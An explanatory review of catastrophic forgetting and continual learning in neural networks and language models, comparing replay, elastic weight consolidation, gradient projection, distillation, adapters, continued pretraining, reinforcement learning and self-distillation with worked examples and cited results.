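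Researchers studied the cause of forgetting in models trained on an artificial grammar. A consistent push moves the weights a distance proportional to ηt, where η is the learning rate and t is the number of steps. Random noise partly cancels itself out, so it moves them only in proportion to η√t. Halving the learning rate should therefore double the time a consistent push takes to cause a given change, but quadruple the time noise takes. The loss of behaviour followed the first pattern and the loss of internal representations followed the second, which suggests that accumulated noise slowly destroys knowledge the model has stopped using. In larger models that write code, the researchers saw a similar difference only in some cases.

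The evidence is less direct for facts that a model learns one at a time. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained a language model on 20 invented facts, one after another, repeating each in two fixed formats. By the end, it answered only 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly. For facts on which it failed every question, a sentence stating the fact still kept a median of 69% of the log-probability it had originally gained. This suggests that a trace remained, but the researchers didn't show that the model could be made to answer correctly again.

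Kim and colleagues measured forgetting in three ways. They tested the model's own output layer, which turns its internal representations into answers; they trained a new classifier on those representations and tested it; and they measured how well the representations separated the classes without any classifier. Forgetting appeared severe by the first measure, almost absent by the second, and somewhere in between by the third. The second measure may understate forgetting, because a new classifier can compensate for representations that have become worse.

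The researchers also retrained only the model's output layer, keeping the rest frozen. After ordinary training on one task after another, this raised average accuracy from 11.1% to 74.7%, closing about three-quarters of the gap to the 96.4% achieved by a model trained on all the tasks together. For three methods designed to limit forgetting, it closed 96% to 99% of the gap. These figures measure how much knowledge was recoverable, not how well the model would work in use, because the researchers retrained the output layer on data from each task before testing it.

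The remaining loss varied a lot between data sets. In two of them, the model had to identify how people, places or organisations in a sentence were related. Retraining the output layer after ordinary training closed almost the whole gap on one but left a gap of about 44 points on the other.

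## Which methods keep old abilities while new ones are learned?

The most dependable way to preserve a network's old abilities is to mix some old examples into the new training data. A developer can also restrict how the weights change, keep the network's outputs close to the old model's, or give each task its own weights. These alternatives need little or no old data, but they preserve less of the old abilities in most comparisons on language models.

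The two-weight model shows where the methods differ. Its weights start at (1, 1). Task A requires the answer 2 on the input (1, 1), and task B requires the answer 0 on the input (1, 0). Only the weights (0, 2) give both answers.

### Replay

Replay means mixing old examples into the training on new ones. The developer keeps some old examples in a buffer, and training minimises

total error = error on new examples + λ · error on replayed examples

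where λ sets how much the old examples count. If the developer replays A's example while the model learns B, training ends at (0, 2).

The model still forgets a little during training. At the start its answer on A is right, so A's example has no effect and training lowers w₁ alone. With equal weighting and small steps, the answer on A falls from 2 to about 1.73 before the growing error on A raises w₂ enough to bring it back. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, show the same dip, known as the stability gap, in a real network. They trained the network on five image tasks in turn and replayed all the old data each time, yet accuracy on the first task dropped sharply when a new task began. Since even full replay doesn't prevent the dip, a better buffer won't either. The dip is a problem for a system that learns while people are using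 it, but it's harmless for a scam filter if the company trains a copy and replaces the live filter only when training ends.

Larger buffers help, but with diminishing returns. In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) trained a network on 100 classes of small photographs, five classes at a time, using a buffer of stored examples. Accuracy rose from 48.7% with 200 stored photographs to 63.3% with 2,560, but doubling the buffer to 5,120 added only 2.1 points. A fixed-size buffer also holds fewer examples of each task as tasks accumulate. For example, a buffer of 5,000 adverts split evenly by week would hold 500 from each week after ten weeks, but only 96 from each after 52.

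The developer also has to decide which stored examples to replay, and when. The simplest rule is to draw them at random at regular intervals. In *MSSR*, Lu, He and colleagues (2026) instead estimate how well the model remembers each example from the model's recent error on it and the time since its last replay. They replay the examples it remembers least well more often, and gradually lengthen the intervals between replays. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on general instructions, then school maths, then competition maths. Its average score was 52.5 without replay, 53.0 with replay at fixed intervals and 54.4 with their schedule. The gain over no replay was only 1.9 points, perhaps because training on three tasks in a row caused little forgetting.

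*Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026) compared replaying old prompts with and without their answers in three small language models. In all three, including the answers protected old facts better.

Replay needs old data, but legal restrictions or users' privacy concerns may rule out storing it. Saha, Garg and Roy (2021) raise the privacy problem in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*. A language model can instead generate its own replay text. Marek and colleagues tested this on a small model that they had trained on 30 billion tokens of web text and then fine-tuned on 10 million tokens of maths. The model forgot least when they trained it to match its old predictions on replayed text, and this worked with both real and self-generated text. But a model can only generate what it has learned and not forgotten, so rare kinds of scam might be missing from its output. It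 might also repeat private details from its training data.

Replay does the most harm after concept drift. If the company's policy has changed, replaying adverts with last year's labels trains the filter to follow the old policy, so the company would have to remove or relabel the affected adverts first.

### Penalties on important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) replaces the old examples with a penalty for changing weights that mattered to the old task. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, compare it to attaching each weight to its old value with a spring, with stiffer springs for more important weights. Training on task B minimises

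L(w) = L_B(w) + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ · (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

L_B is the error on the new task, wᵢ* is the value of weight i after training on the old task, and Fᵢ is that weight's importance to the old task.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. Training on A makes some settings of the weights more plausible than others, and this distribution should be the starting assumption for B. It is too complicated to calculate exactly, so EWC approximates it with a bell curve centered on the old weights. The curve is narrow for weights that A's data determine precisely and wide for the rest.

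The importance Fᵢ comes from the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in a weight would alter the model's predicted probabilities:

Fᵢ = average over old inputs x of Σ_y p(y | x) · (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂wᵢ)²

In the two-weight model, with the usual squared error, the importance of each weight is the square of its input on task A, so both weights have an importance of 1. With λ = 1, training minimises

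½w₁² + ½(w₁ − 1)² + ½(w₂ − 1)²

The minimum is at (0.5, 1), where the model answers 1.5 on A instead of 2 and 0.5 on B instead of 0, an error of 0.5 on each. Changing λ only moves error from one task to the other. With λ = 9, the errors are 0.1 on A and 0.9 on B.

EWC misses the solution because it rates each weight separately. Task A depends only on the sum of the two weights, so lowering w₁ does no harm if w₂ rises by the same amount. The full Fisher information is a matrix with an entry for every pair of weights, and EWC keeps only its diagonal. With the full matrix, the penalty in this example would be

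(λ/2) · (change in w₁ + change in w₂)²

This is zero at (0, 2), so training would find the right answer.

For a network with a million weights, however, the full matrix has a trillion entries. In *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018) keep only the interactions between weights in the same layer and approximate them with two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this reduces a trillion entries to two million. They trained a small network on 50 versions of handwritten digits, each with its pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. The network's accuracy averaged over 90% across all 50, almost as good as that of a network trained on all the data together, while methods that ignored interactions did substantially worse.

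Kirkpatrick and colleagues found a sign of the same weakness in their own method, EWC. They added random noise to the weights of a network that played the video game Breakout, but only in directions that the diagonal Fisher information rated as having no effect. This noise lowered the score as much as noise that EWC's penalty would have allowed. They concluded that EWC is overconfident about which weights are unimportant. Even so, a network trained on ten games in turn learned to play several of them with EWC, but never more than one with ordinary training. The EWC network still scored lower than ten separate networks would have.

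EWC needs little memory or computation. It stores two extra numbers for each weight, its old value and its importance, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of weights and examples. Many programmers save more time by calculating the importance incorrectly. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) describes a common shortcut that uses only the correct label instead of all possible labels.

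Suppose the filter gives an advert's correct label a probability of 0.99. The exact formula multiplies the advert's contribution by 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, but the shortcut multiplies it by 0.01², or 0.0001. If the correct label gets a probability of only 0.01, the exact factor is still 0.0099, but the shortcut's is 0.98. The shortcut therefore bases importance almost entirely on adverts the filter gets wrong, although the aim is to protect what it gets right. Popular software libraries also add up the gradients of many examples before squaring them, so opposite gradients cancel out.

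van de Ven tested these versions on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs, divided into five tasks of two classes each. Final accuracy was 69.5% without EWC, 83.4% with the libraries' version and 84.9% with the exact formula. Calculating the exact formula on just 500 old examples gave 84.6% and made training only 7% longer. This was an easy setting, because the network always knew which task it faced. Saha and colleagues note that penalty methods do worse without that information, and on longer sequences of tasks.

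### Gradient projection

A stricter approach blocks every change that would affect old answers. Saha and colleagues show that in a layer of a network, the gradient for an example is the error multiplied by the layer's input. Training therefore moves the weights only along the inputs. Task B's gradient at the start is g = (1, 0), which partly overlaps with A's input, a = (1, 1). Projection subtracts the overlap:

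g′ = g − ((g · a) / (a · a)) · a = (0.5, −0.5)

Each step now lowers w₁ and raises w₂ by the same amount. The model again reaches (0, 2), but this time its answer on A stays at 2 throughout.

*Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to whole networks. After each task, the method stores the gradients of the network's outputs on some of the task's examples and keeps later updates at right angles to all of them. It uses output gradients because error gradients are close to zero on anything the network has learned well, so they can't be used to identify what to protect.

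Each stored gradient contains one number for every weight in the network. Their network for handwritten digits had about 90,000 weights, so 200 gradients contain about 18 million numbers, over a hundred times as many as 200 images. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) notes that each update also has to be compared with every stored gradient. Saha and colleagues need far less memory because they store the main directions of each layer's inputs instead. After a task, they run a sample of its examples through the network, record the inputs to each layer, and keep the fewest directions that account for a chosen share of those inputs. They don't keep any raw data.

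Projection fails when no free directions remain. *TRGP* (2022) shows that if a new task's inputs all lie within the space that the old inputs cover, the projected gradient is zero and the network learns nothing. The two-weight model reaches this point after two tasks, because the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0) together cover every direction. Strict projection would leave it unable to learn a third. This would be a serious weakness in the scam filter. Rental scams copy honest adverts, so their internal representations may lie mostly in directions that the filter is protecting.

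Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's gradient episodic memory (GEM) is more permissive. It lets old answers change as long as they don't get worse:

1. GEM calculates the gradient g on the new examples.
2. For each old task k, it calculates the gradient gₖ on that task's stored examples.
3. If g · gₖ is zero or positive for every old task, it uses g unchanged.
4. Otherwise it replaces g with the closest vector that meets this condition for every old task.

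In the two-weight model, GEM doesn't constrain its first step because the gradient of A's error is still zero. If that step lowers w₁ to 0.9, the answer on A falls to 1.9. From then on the gradients conflict, so GEM projects each update and holds the answer at 1.9, ending at (0, 1.9). A smaller first step would lower the answer less.

GEM's main drawback is that it calculates a gradient for every old task at every step. A later version, A-GEM, reduces this to one gradient averaged over all the old tasks. On 20 tasks with rotated digits, where the network saw each example once, GEM reached 86% accuracy, compared with 55% for EWC and 53% for ordinary training. Farajtabar and colleagues trained a network on five versions of the digits with shuffled pixels, then tested it on the first. It scored 61% after ordinary training, 65% with EWC, 80% with their own projection method and 86% with A-GEM.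 Training on all five together gave 93%.

Hess and colleagues tried combining replay with GEM's projection to remove the dip that replay causes, but found no clear and consistent benefit.

### Distillation from the old model

Distillation trains one model to reproduce the outputs of another. In 2016, Li and Hoiem used it to reduce forgetting in their method, Learning without Forgetting. The developer runs the new task's examples through the old model and records its outputs. The developer then adds an output layer for the new task and trains the network on the new labels, penalizing it if its outputs for the old tasks drift from the recorded ones. This requires a copy of the old model, or its recorded outputs, but no old data.

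The result depends heavily on which inputs are used to match the new model's outputs to the old model's. In the two-weight model, the only new input is B's, for which the old model outputs 1 and the correct answer is 0. If these two targets are weighted equally, training ends at (0.5, 1), the same poor compromise as EWC. If the developer had kept A's input, even without its label, the old model's output of 2 would serve as the target and training would end at (0, 2).

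Li and Hoiem's separate output layers reduce this conflict because the old and new answers come from different parts of the network. The scam filter has only one output, so when a specialist labels a rental advert "scam", matching the old filter's output of 0.01 pulls the new filter back towards the mistake. Rental adverts reveal little about how the old filter recognises lottery scams, so matching its outputs on them may not preserve that ability. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also object that holding old predictions fixed prevents new learning from improving them.

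For language models, the evidence is mixed. Marek and colleagues got the least forgetting by matching the old model's predictions on replayed text, but in *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, matching a teacher model gave more variable results than replaying old questions with their answers.

### Separate weights for each task

A network can't forget an old task if training never changes the weights it uses for that task. In the two-weight model, the developer could keep (1, 1) for A and train a copy to (0, 1) for B. Both answers would be right as long as the system correctly identified the task. Using B's weights on A's input would give 1 instead of 2.

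Progressive networks work in a similar way. For each new task, the developer freezes the existing network and adds another, called a column. *Continual deep reinforcement learning with task-agnostic policy distillation* explains that connections from the older columns let the new one reuse what they learned. The system grows with every task. If each column connects to all the earlier ones, ten tasks need ten columns and 45 sets of connections between them.

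Low-rank adapters are much smaller. The developer freezes a layer's weight matrix W and trains a correction AB, where A is a tall, narrow matrix and B is a short, wide one. The layer then uses W + AB. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W has 16.8 million weights. If A has eight columns and B has eight rows, the adapter has about 66,000 weights, or 0.4% as many, so storing a separate adapter for every task is practical.

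Choosing the right adapter is harder. Suppose the company trains one each for lottery, investment and rental scams. Adverts aren't labelled by type of scam, and recognising that an advert might be a rental scam is already much of the filter's job. The company could run every adapter and block an advert if any of them flags it, but false alarms would add up. If each adapter blocks 1% of legitimate adverts and their mistakes are independent, three adapters would block about 3%. With a new adapter every week, the figure would reach 41% after a year.

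Some systems can infer which task they are doing. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' game-playing network inferred the game from the pixels on the screen, and telling it which game it was playing improved its score only modestly. Inferring the task may be harder with scams, which are designed to look like honest adverts, than with video games, which look very different from one another. Hess and colleagues add that using separate weights for different tasks limits how much learning one task can help with another.

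O-LoRA adds all the adapters together, so it doesn't have to choose among them. It trains each new adapter in directions at right angles to the earlier ones, which reduces interference much as gradient projection does. But it must store more adapter weights with every task (*From Weights to Features*, 2026).

### How the methods compare on language models

*FOREVER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared many of these methods on Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 600 million parameters. The table shows average scores after 15 tasks in a row, for two sets of tasks. The replay methods could store 2% of each task's training data, or about 20 examples per task.

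| Method | First set: average score | First set: backward transfer | Second set (text generation): average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.0 | −17.5 | 8.2 |
| EWC | 44.8 | −13.8 | 32.9 |
| O-LoRA | 54.1 | −12.4 | 23.7 |
| Replay of stored examples | 65.1 | −11.4 | 34.6 |
| SSR (replay with generated examples) | 67.5 | −9.0 | 40.1 |
| FOREVER | 69.4 | −5.0 | 42.1 |
| All tasks together | 77.8 | – | 48.2 |

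On the first set, replaying about 20 examples per task closed 70% of the gap between ordinary fine-tuning and training on all tasks together, while EWC closed 21%. On the second set, EWC came close to simple replay, and O-LoRA did much worse than both.

On the first set, replay helped mainly by improving how well the model learned each task. Calculated from the average score and the backward transfer, the model's average score on tasks it had just learned was about 52 with ordinary fine-tuning and 76 with replay. Better initial learning accounts for about 23 points of replay's 29-point advantage, and better retention for only 6. Old examples may have helped the model with new tasks, or kept it able to learn them.

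FOREVER, Feng and colleagues' own method, decides when to replay by measuring how far the weights have moved since the start of the current task. It also penalizes moving away from the old weights, more strongly when the model is changing quickly.

Replay doesn't always improve on ordinary sequential training. In *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama on seven tasks. It averaged 36.5 after ordinary sequential training, 33.4 with replay and 22.7 with EWC. The EWC model scored zero on the last task, so it had probably failed to learn that task rather than forgotten it. Liu and colleagues attribute this to poor estimates of the Fisher information, though an overly strong penalty could have the same effect. In a different test, replay raised the score of GPT-2, a much older and weaker model,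 from 5.9 to 7.6. Liu and colleagues suggest that stronger models gain less from replay because they memorise less and learn more transferable skills.

The ranking of methods also depends on the model. *From Weights to Features* tested several methods on a sequence of eight tasks. O-LoRA had the highest average score with one of Google's Gemma models, but with Llama-3.1-8B it scored 11 points lower than a method that combined replay with limits on changes to internal representations. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) still concludes from earlier research that replay scales to large language models better than weight penalties or separate parameters do.

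Another option is to change the new examples. In *Combating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Domain Adaptation via Knowledge Recasting*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) add a general procedure to each new maths problem, such as "isolate the variable, solve, and check". The aim is for the model to learn unfamiliar problems as new uses of methods it already knows. For a small Qwen model trained on four maths topics in a row, this cut the average drop in score on earlier topics from 42.4 points to 7.1. But the model's final average across the four topics was 25.1%, slightly below the 26.3% it scored before any of this training.

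### Training from scratch on the buffer

In 2020, Prabhu, Torr and Dokania tested a deliberately simple method called GDumb. It fills a buffer with roughly equal numbers of examples from each class. To make predictions, it trains a network from scratch on the buffer alone. GDumb matched or beat specialised methods in many of the settings that researchers had used to test them.

GDumb's result reflects poorly on the specialised methods, which had the same size of buffer and also trained on all the examples GDumb discarded. A method that does no better than GDumb has gained nothing from that extra data. The result also suggests that some benchmarks were too easy to solve with a small buffer. It doesn't show that retraining on a small buffer is a good way to update a large language model, since a few thousand examples can't replace the model's original training.

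Hess and colleagues note that continual learning experiments usually limit the size of the buffer, the amount of computation, or both. Prabhu and colleagues argued in 2023 that computation is the more realistic limit, because storage is cheap. In *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, they let every method keep its old data but gave each the same amount of computation. None of the specialised methods they tested did better than replaying old examples chosen uniformly at random. Distillation and elaborate selection rules take computation that could otherwise be used for more training steps.

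The scam filter is a good example of this. At 500 labels a week, the company buys 26,000 a year for about $240,000. If each advert takes up two kilobytes, a year's adverts fit into 52 megabytes, so deleting any to save space would make no sense.

Computation grows much faster if the company retrains on everything. A weekly pass through all the labels collected so far adds up to 689,000 examples over the year, while replaying one old advert for each new one needs only about 52,000. Even the larger number is manageable for a small classifier, so the company could retrain from scratch each week on every label that is still correct. Each pass takes far more computation for a large language model, and a company that fine-tunes another developer's model usually doesn't have the original training data to replay.

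## Can large language models be updated again and again?

Developers can update a large language model repeatedly with little loss in its average scores, especially if they mix old text into the new or train the model on its own outputs. The longest sequence of updates described below covers more than a hundred months of web text, though the models were fairly small. Models still lose individual facts and skills, even when their average scores hold steady.

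### Continued pretraining

Pretraining is the main training run, in which a language model learns to predict the next token across a vast amount of text. Continued pretraining extends this training to newer text. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually raise it at the start of pretraining and then gradually lower it to a small value. If they continue at that small value, the model adapts slowly to the new text, but if they raise the rate again, it learns faster and forgets more.

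In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) raised the learning rate again, then lowered it, and replaced some of the new text with old text. They used 5% old text when moving from one English collection to another and 25% when moving from English to German. The updated models matched models trained from scratch on all the data in text prediction and average benchmark scores. The English test included a model with 10 billion parameters, but the largest model in the German test had 405 million.

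As with the scam filter, continued pretraining saves more work over retraining from scratch as the number of updates grows. If ten equal batches of text arrive one per year, retraining each year on all the text so far means processing 55 batches in total. Continued pretraining processes only ten, because the replayed text takes the place of some new text.

Ten batches is still a short sequence. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained models in sequence on 114 monthly snapshots of the web, from May 2013 to July 2024. They compared these with seven models trained from scratch, one for roughly every two years of that period. The table shows log-perplexity for models with 3 billion parameters, relative to a model trained on all the months at once. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

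| Method | Tokens processed | Older months | Current month |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | 440 billion | +0.082 | −0.011 |
| EWC | 440 billion | +0.055 | +0.011 |
| Half old text, with a falling peak learning rate | 440 billion | −0.002 | +0.016 |
| Seven models trained from scratch | 1.16 trillion | −0.003 | +0.037 |

When the model was updated with new text only, its perplexity on text from older months was about 8.5% higher than that of the model trained on everything. Replay, which mixes older text into each update, removed this gap. The model updated with replay also did better on the current month than the seven retrained models, mainly because those models could be almost two years out of date, and it needed 2.6 times less computation.

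Replay improved predictions about NumPy, a software library from 1995, but worsened them for PyTorch, a library from 2016, because much of the replayed text was older than PyTorch. The models trained from scratch still did clearly better on NumPy and slightly better on general benchmarks.

### Gains that hide losses

In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) updated six existing models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using web text from after each model's original training period. They didn't deliberately add old text, but only 30% to 40% of the web addresses in each snapshot were new, so the training data still repeated many old pages. On a scale from 0 to 1, each model's average score on 13 general benchmarks stayed within 0.01 of its starting value. Five of the six models also got better at answering questions about news from both before and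 after their original training ended.

The averages conceal a lot of forgetting. On true-or-false questions about older news, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model corrected its answers to 26.0% of the questions but started getting another 9.3% wrong. Across 191 comparisons, with different models and settings, the share of answers lost followed this line:

share lost ≈ 0.60 · share gained + 0.025

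For each answer a model gained, it lost about 0.6 answers that it used to get right. No setting produced large gains with almost no losses.

Some of the gains probably don't reflect new knowledge either. OLMo 2's net gain on true-or-false questions was larger for old news (16.7 points) than for new news (12.2 points). Öncel and colleagues attribute this to the repeated web pages, but the model may also have become better at answering true-or-false questions. On multiple-choice questions, the gains were 2.0 points for old news and 5.8 points for new news, which looks more like learning about recent events.

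The best learning rate depends on the goal. In one small Gemma model, knowledge of the news peaked at a learning rate of 0.00003 and collapsed at higher rates, while general benchmark scores were still rising at ten times that rate. A developer who chose the learning rate using only general benchmarks could therefore damage the model's knowledge of specific facts.

Models with more original training for their size mostly learned less. OLMo 2 7B, originally trained on about 600 tokens per parameter, gained the most, while Llama-3.2-1B, trained on up to 9,000, got slightly worse at both old and new questions. This matters for repeated updates because each one adds training. Li and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter models had been trained on only about 150 tokens per parameter after all 114 months, so their success doesn't show that a heavily trained model could absorb as many updates.

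### Why a model forgets less when it trains on its own outputs

After pretraining, developers teach a model specific skills in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers that a person or another model has written. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy, meaning the model trains on outputs it has just produced.

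Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on maths, science questions and software tool use, with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and on a simulated robot task. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare ones that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning left scores on unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially.

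Their explanation is that a task often has many correct answers, and reinforcement learning finds a solution close to what the model already does. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model π₀ and the trained model π, averaged over prompts x from the new task:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ_y π₀(y | x) · ln( π₀(y | x) / π(y | x) )

Suppose the scam filter is a language model that explains its verdicts. Shown a particular scam, it gives a correct verdict in plain sentences 60% of the time, gives a correct verdict as a checklist 20% of the time, and is wrong otherwise. The specialists who write the training answers always use checklists. Here is what the two methods might produce if both reached 99% accuracy:

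| Reply | Original model | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain sentences | 60% | 74% | 1% |
| Correct, checklist | 20% | 25% | 98% |
| Wrong | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| KL divergence from original | 0 | 0.43 | 2.74 |

Reinforcement learning moves probability from the wrong replies to the correct ones, keeping the correct replies in their old proportions. Supervised fine-tuning also makes the model abandon plain sentences, a change unrelated to spotting scams. If the filter could answer only "scam" or "honest", there would be just one correct reply, and reinforcement learning would presumably lose this advantage.

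In a small test network, the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

Two further experiments suggest that the training data matter more than the algorithm. In the first, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model only on its own correct answers, without penalising its wrong ones, and it forgot roughly as little as a model trained with full reinforcement learning. A model trained on outside data, with wrong answers penalised, forgot roughly as much as one trained with supervised fine-tuning. In the second experiment, they calculated which correct labels would keep the divergence lowest in the small network. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

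They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges on the perfect solution closest to the original model. But the proof uses the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π ‖ π₀), which predicted forgetting slightly less well in the small network. It also doesn't explain why a larger change in the model's behavior on the new task should harm its performance on old ones.

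### How well the explanation has held up

Later studies mostly agree that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but they find that the divergence predicts forgetting less well. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), the correlation between the two was 0.52, so a straight-line fit would explain only about 27% of the variation in forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's internal circuits than supervised fine-tuning did, but learned the new task more slowly.

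Supervised fine-tuning also does less harm when the example answers resemble what the model would write anyway. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training on answers from a large Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model. This fits the idea that distance from the original model affects forgetting.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) present the most serious challenge in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*. They suspected that earlier tests were too easy because the models had probably seen similar data during pretraining, so they trained a 4-billion-parameter image-and-text model on five recent tasks in a row, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. GRPO and GSPO in the table are standard reinforcement learning methods.

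| Method | Average just after learning each task | Average after all five | Eleven general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | 44.9% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 53.1% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 50.9% |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% | 64.3% |

The original model scored 59.5% on the general benchmarks, so with both standard methods it lost general ability as well as newly learned skills, though less than with supervised fine-tuning.

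Luo and colleagues argue that developers should measure the divergence on the old tasks, because that is where forgetting happens. They prove that the drop in an old task's average reward is at most

B · √( (H/2) · KL per token on the old task )

where B is the range of possible rewards and H is the maximum length of a reply in tokens. This bound is very loose. For 200-token replies scored 0 or 1, a divergence of 0.01 per token gives a bound of 1, which guarantees nothing.

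The paper's own method, CPO, needs no old data. After each task, it records which weights changed most and penalises changes to them in later tasks. CPO resembles EWC, but it estimates each weight's importance from how much it changed, which avoids calculating the Fisher information. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights barely helped, so the choice of weights matters.

### Learning from examples through self-distillation

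Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, and a company may have only examples of good ones. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found a way to use such examples while still training the model on its own outputs:

1. The model writes a reply to a prompt without seeing the example answer.
2. A second copy, the teacher, sees the prompt and an expert's answer. It calculates how likely it would be to choose each possible next token at every point in the first copy's reply.
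3. Training moves the first copy's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The teacher's weights slowly follow those of the copy being trained. On a tool-use task, giving the model the expert's answer raised its success rate from 42% to 100%. The teacher also diverged less from the original model (0.68) than a model fine-tuned on the same answers did (1.26).

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned three skills in turn this way and kept the earlier ones. With ordinary fine-tuning, it lost each skill as it learned the next. The researchers also taught the model facts from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025. Indirect questions depend on the new facts without mentioning them. One example is which countries needed humanitarian aid that year.

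| Method | Fully correct answers | Correct on indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, but the right article supplied each time | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning because the model was too weak to learn much from the example in its prompt. The trained model also sometimes began replies with phrases like "Based on the text", although the prompt included no such text. Ignoring the first few tokens during training mostly fixed this.

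A related method was much less stable over a longer sequence. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), in which the teacher sees feedback on the model's attempts. They trained a model on maths, science, tool use and coding in turn. With a fixed teacher, the maths score rose from 33% to 56%, then fell to 34% by the end. The tool-use score finished at 10%, down from the original model's 49%. When the teacher was updated quickly to follow the trained model, performance collapsed to near zero after the third task. A model trained with GRPO reached only 45% in maths at first, but ended above the original model in every category.

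Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse to a feedback loop in which the teacher picks up the trained model's bad habits and then passes them back. SDPO corrects every token, so it can reinforce one bad habit many times in a single reply. In maths training, updating the teacher every ten steps and freezing it in between raised the average score from 65.3% to 71.8%. These results show that training on a model's own outputs doesn't by itself prevent forgetting. They don't directly contradict the three-skill experiment, which used expert answers and fewer tasks.

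### Sparse memory updates

Another approach limits how many weights each update can change. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues used a model with a memory layer, which has a very large number of small slots but uses only a few for each token. To teach the model a new fact, they updated only the slots that the model used heavily for that fact and rarely for ordinary pretraining text.

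After the model learned a set of new facts, its score on a separate set of general-knowledge questions fell by 11%. The score fell by 89% with full fine-tuning and by 71% with low-rank adapters, although all three methods taught the new facts about equally well. The main limitation is that the method requires a memory layer, which most existing models lack. The experiments tested only factual questions, so they don't show whether the method can teach a skill such as programming, which may need changes throughout the network.

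### Models that write their own training data

Self-generated replay, which Marek and colleagues tested on a small pretrained model, is harder with a chatbot because a chatbot produces replies to users rather than samples of everything it learned in pretraining. But Marek and colleagues found that a 1-billion-parameter Llama chatbot would write articles, stories and code when given only the marker for the start of a text. They then trained it to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, while keeping its predictions on these samples close to what they had been before this training. This almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge.

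Replay also makes training faster, because it lets the developer use a high learning rate without the usual forgetting. A low rate reduces forgetting too, but it needs many more steps.

*Self-Preservation in Language Models* (Cho, Chunara and Behrouz, 2026) tested whether replay protects abilities that the replayed examples don't cover. The researchers had Qwen models generate questions and answers to replay for four familiar tasks, then tested the models on four others. When a 4-billion-parameter model learned to judge the stance of Chinese texts, its average score on those other tasks fell by 4.3 points without replay and rose by 1.1 points with it.

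However, replay examples leave less room for new ones in training. Replacing 59 of 256 new medical examples with replay reduced the largest performance drop on an old task from 1.6 points to 0.7, but it also reduced the gain in medical accuracy from 1.2 points to 0.5.

In Cho and colleagues' best result from combining all four tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model kept 96% of its previously correct answers on the other tasks after one update, even with replay. If every update lost 4% of the remaining answers, about 66% of the original correct answers would survive ten updates. The real figure could be higher, because later updates might restore some lost answers, but Cho and colleagues didn't test a long sequence of updates.

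Models can also write training data about new information. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) introduced SEAL, a method in which a model reads a passage and writes notes on what follows from it. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the model on the notes, then test how well the copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it. They reward the model for notes that lead to better answers, so it gradually learns to write more useful ones.

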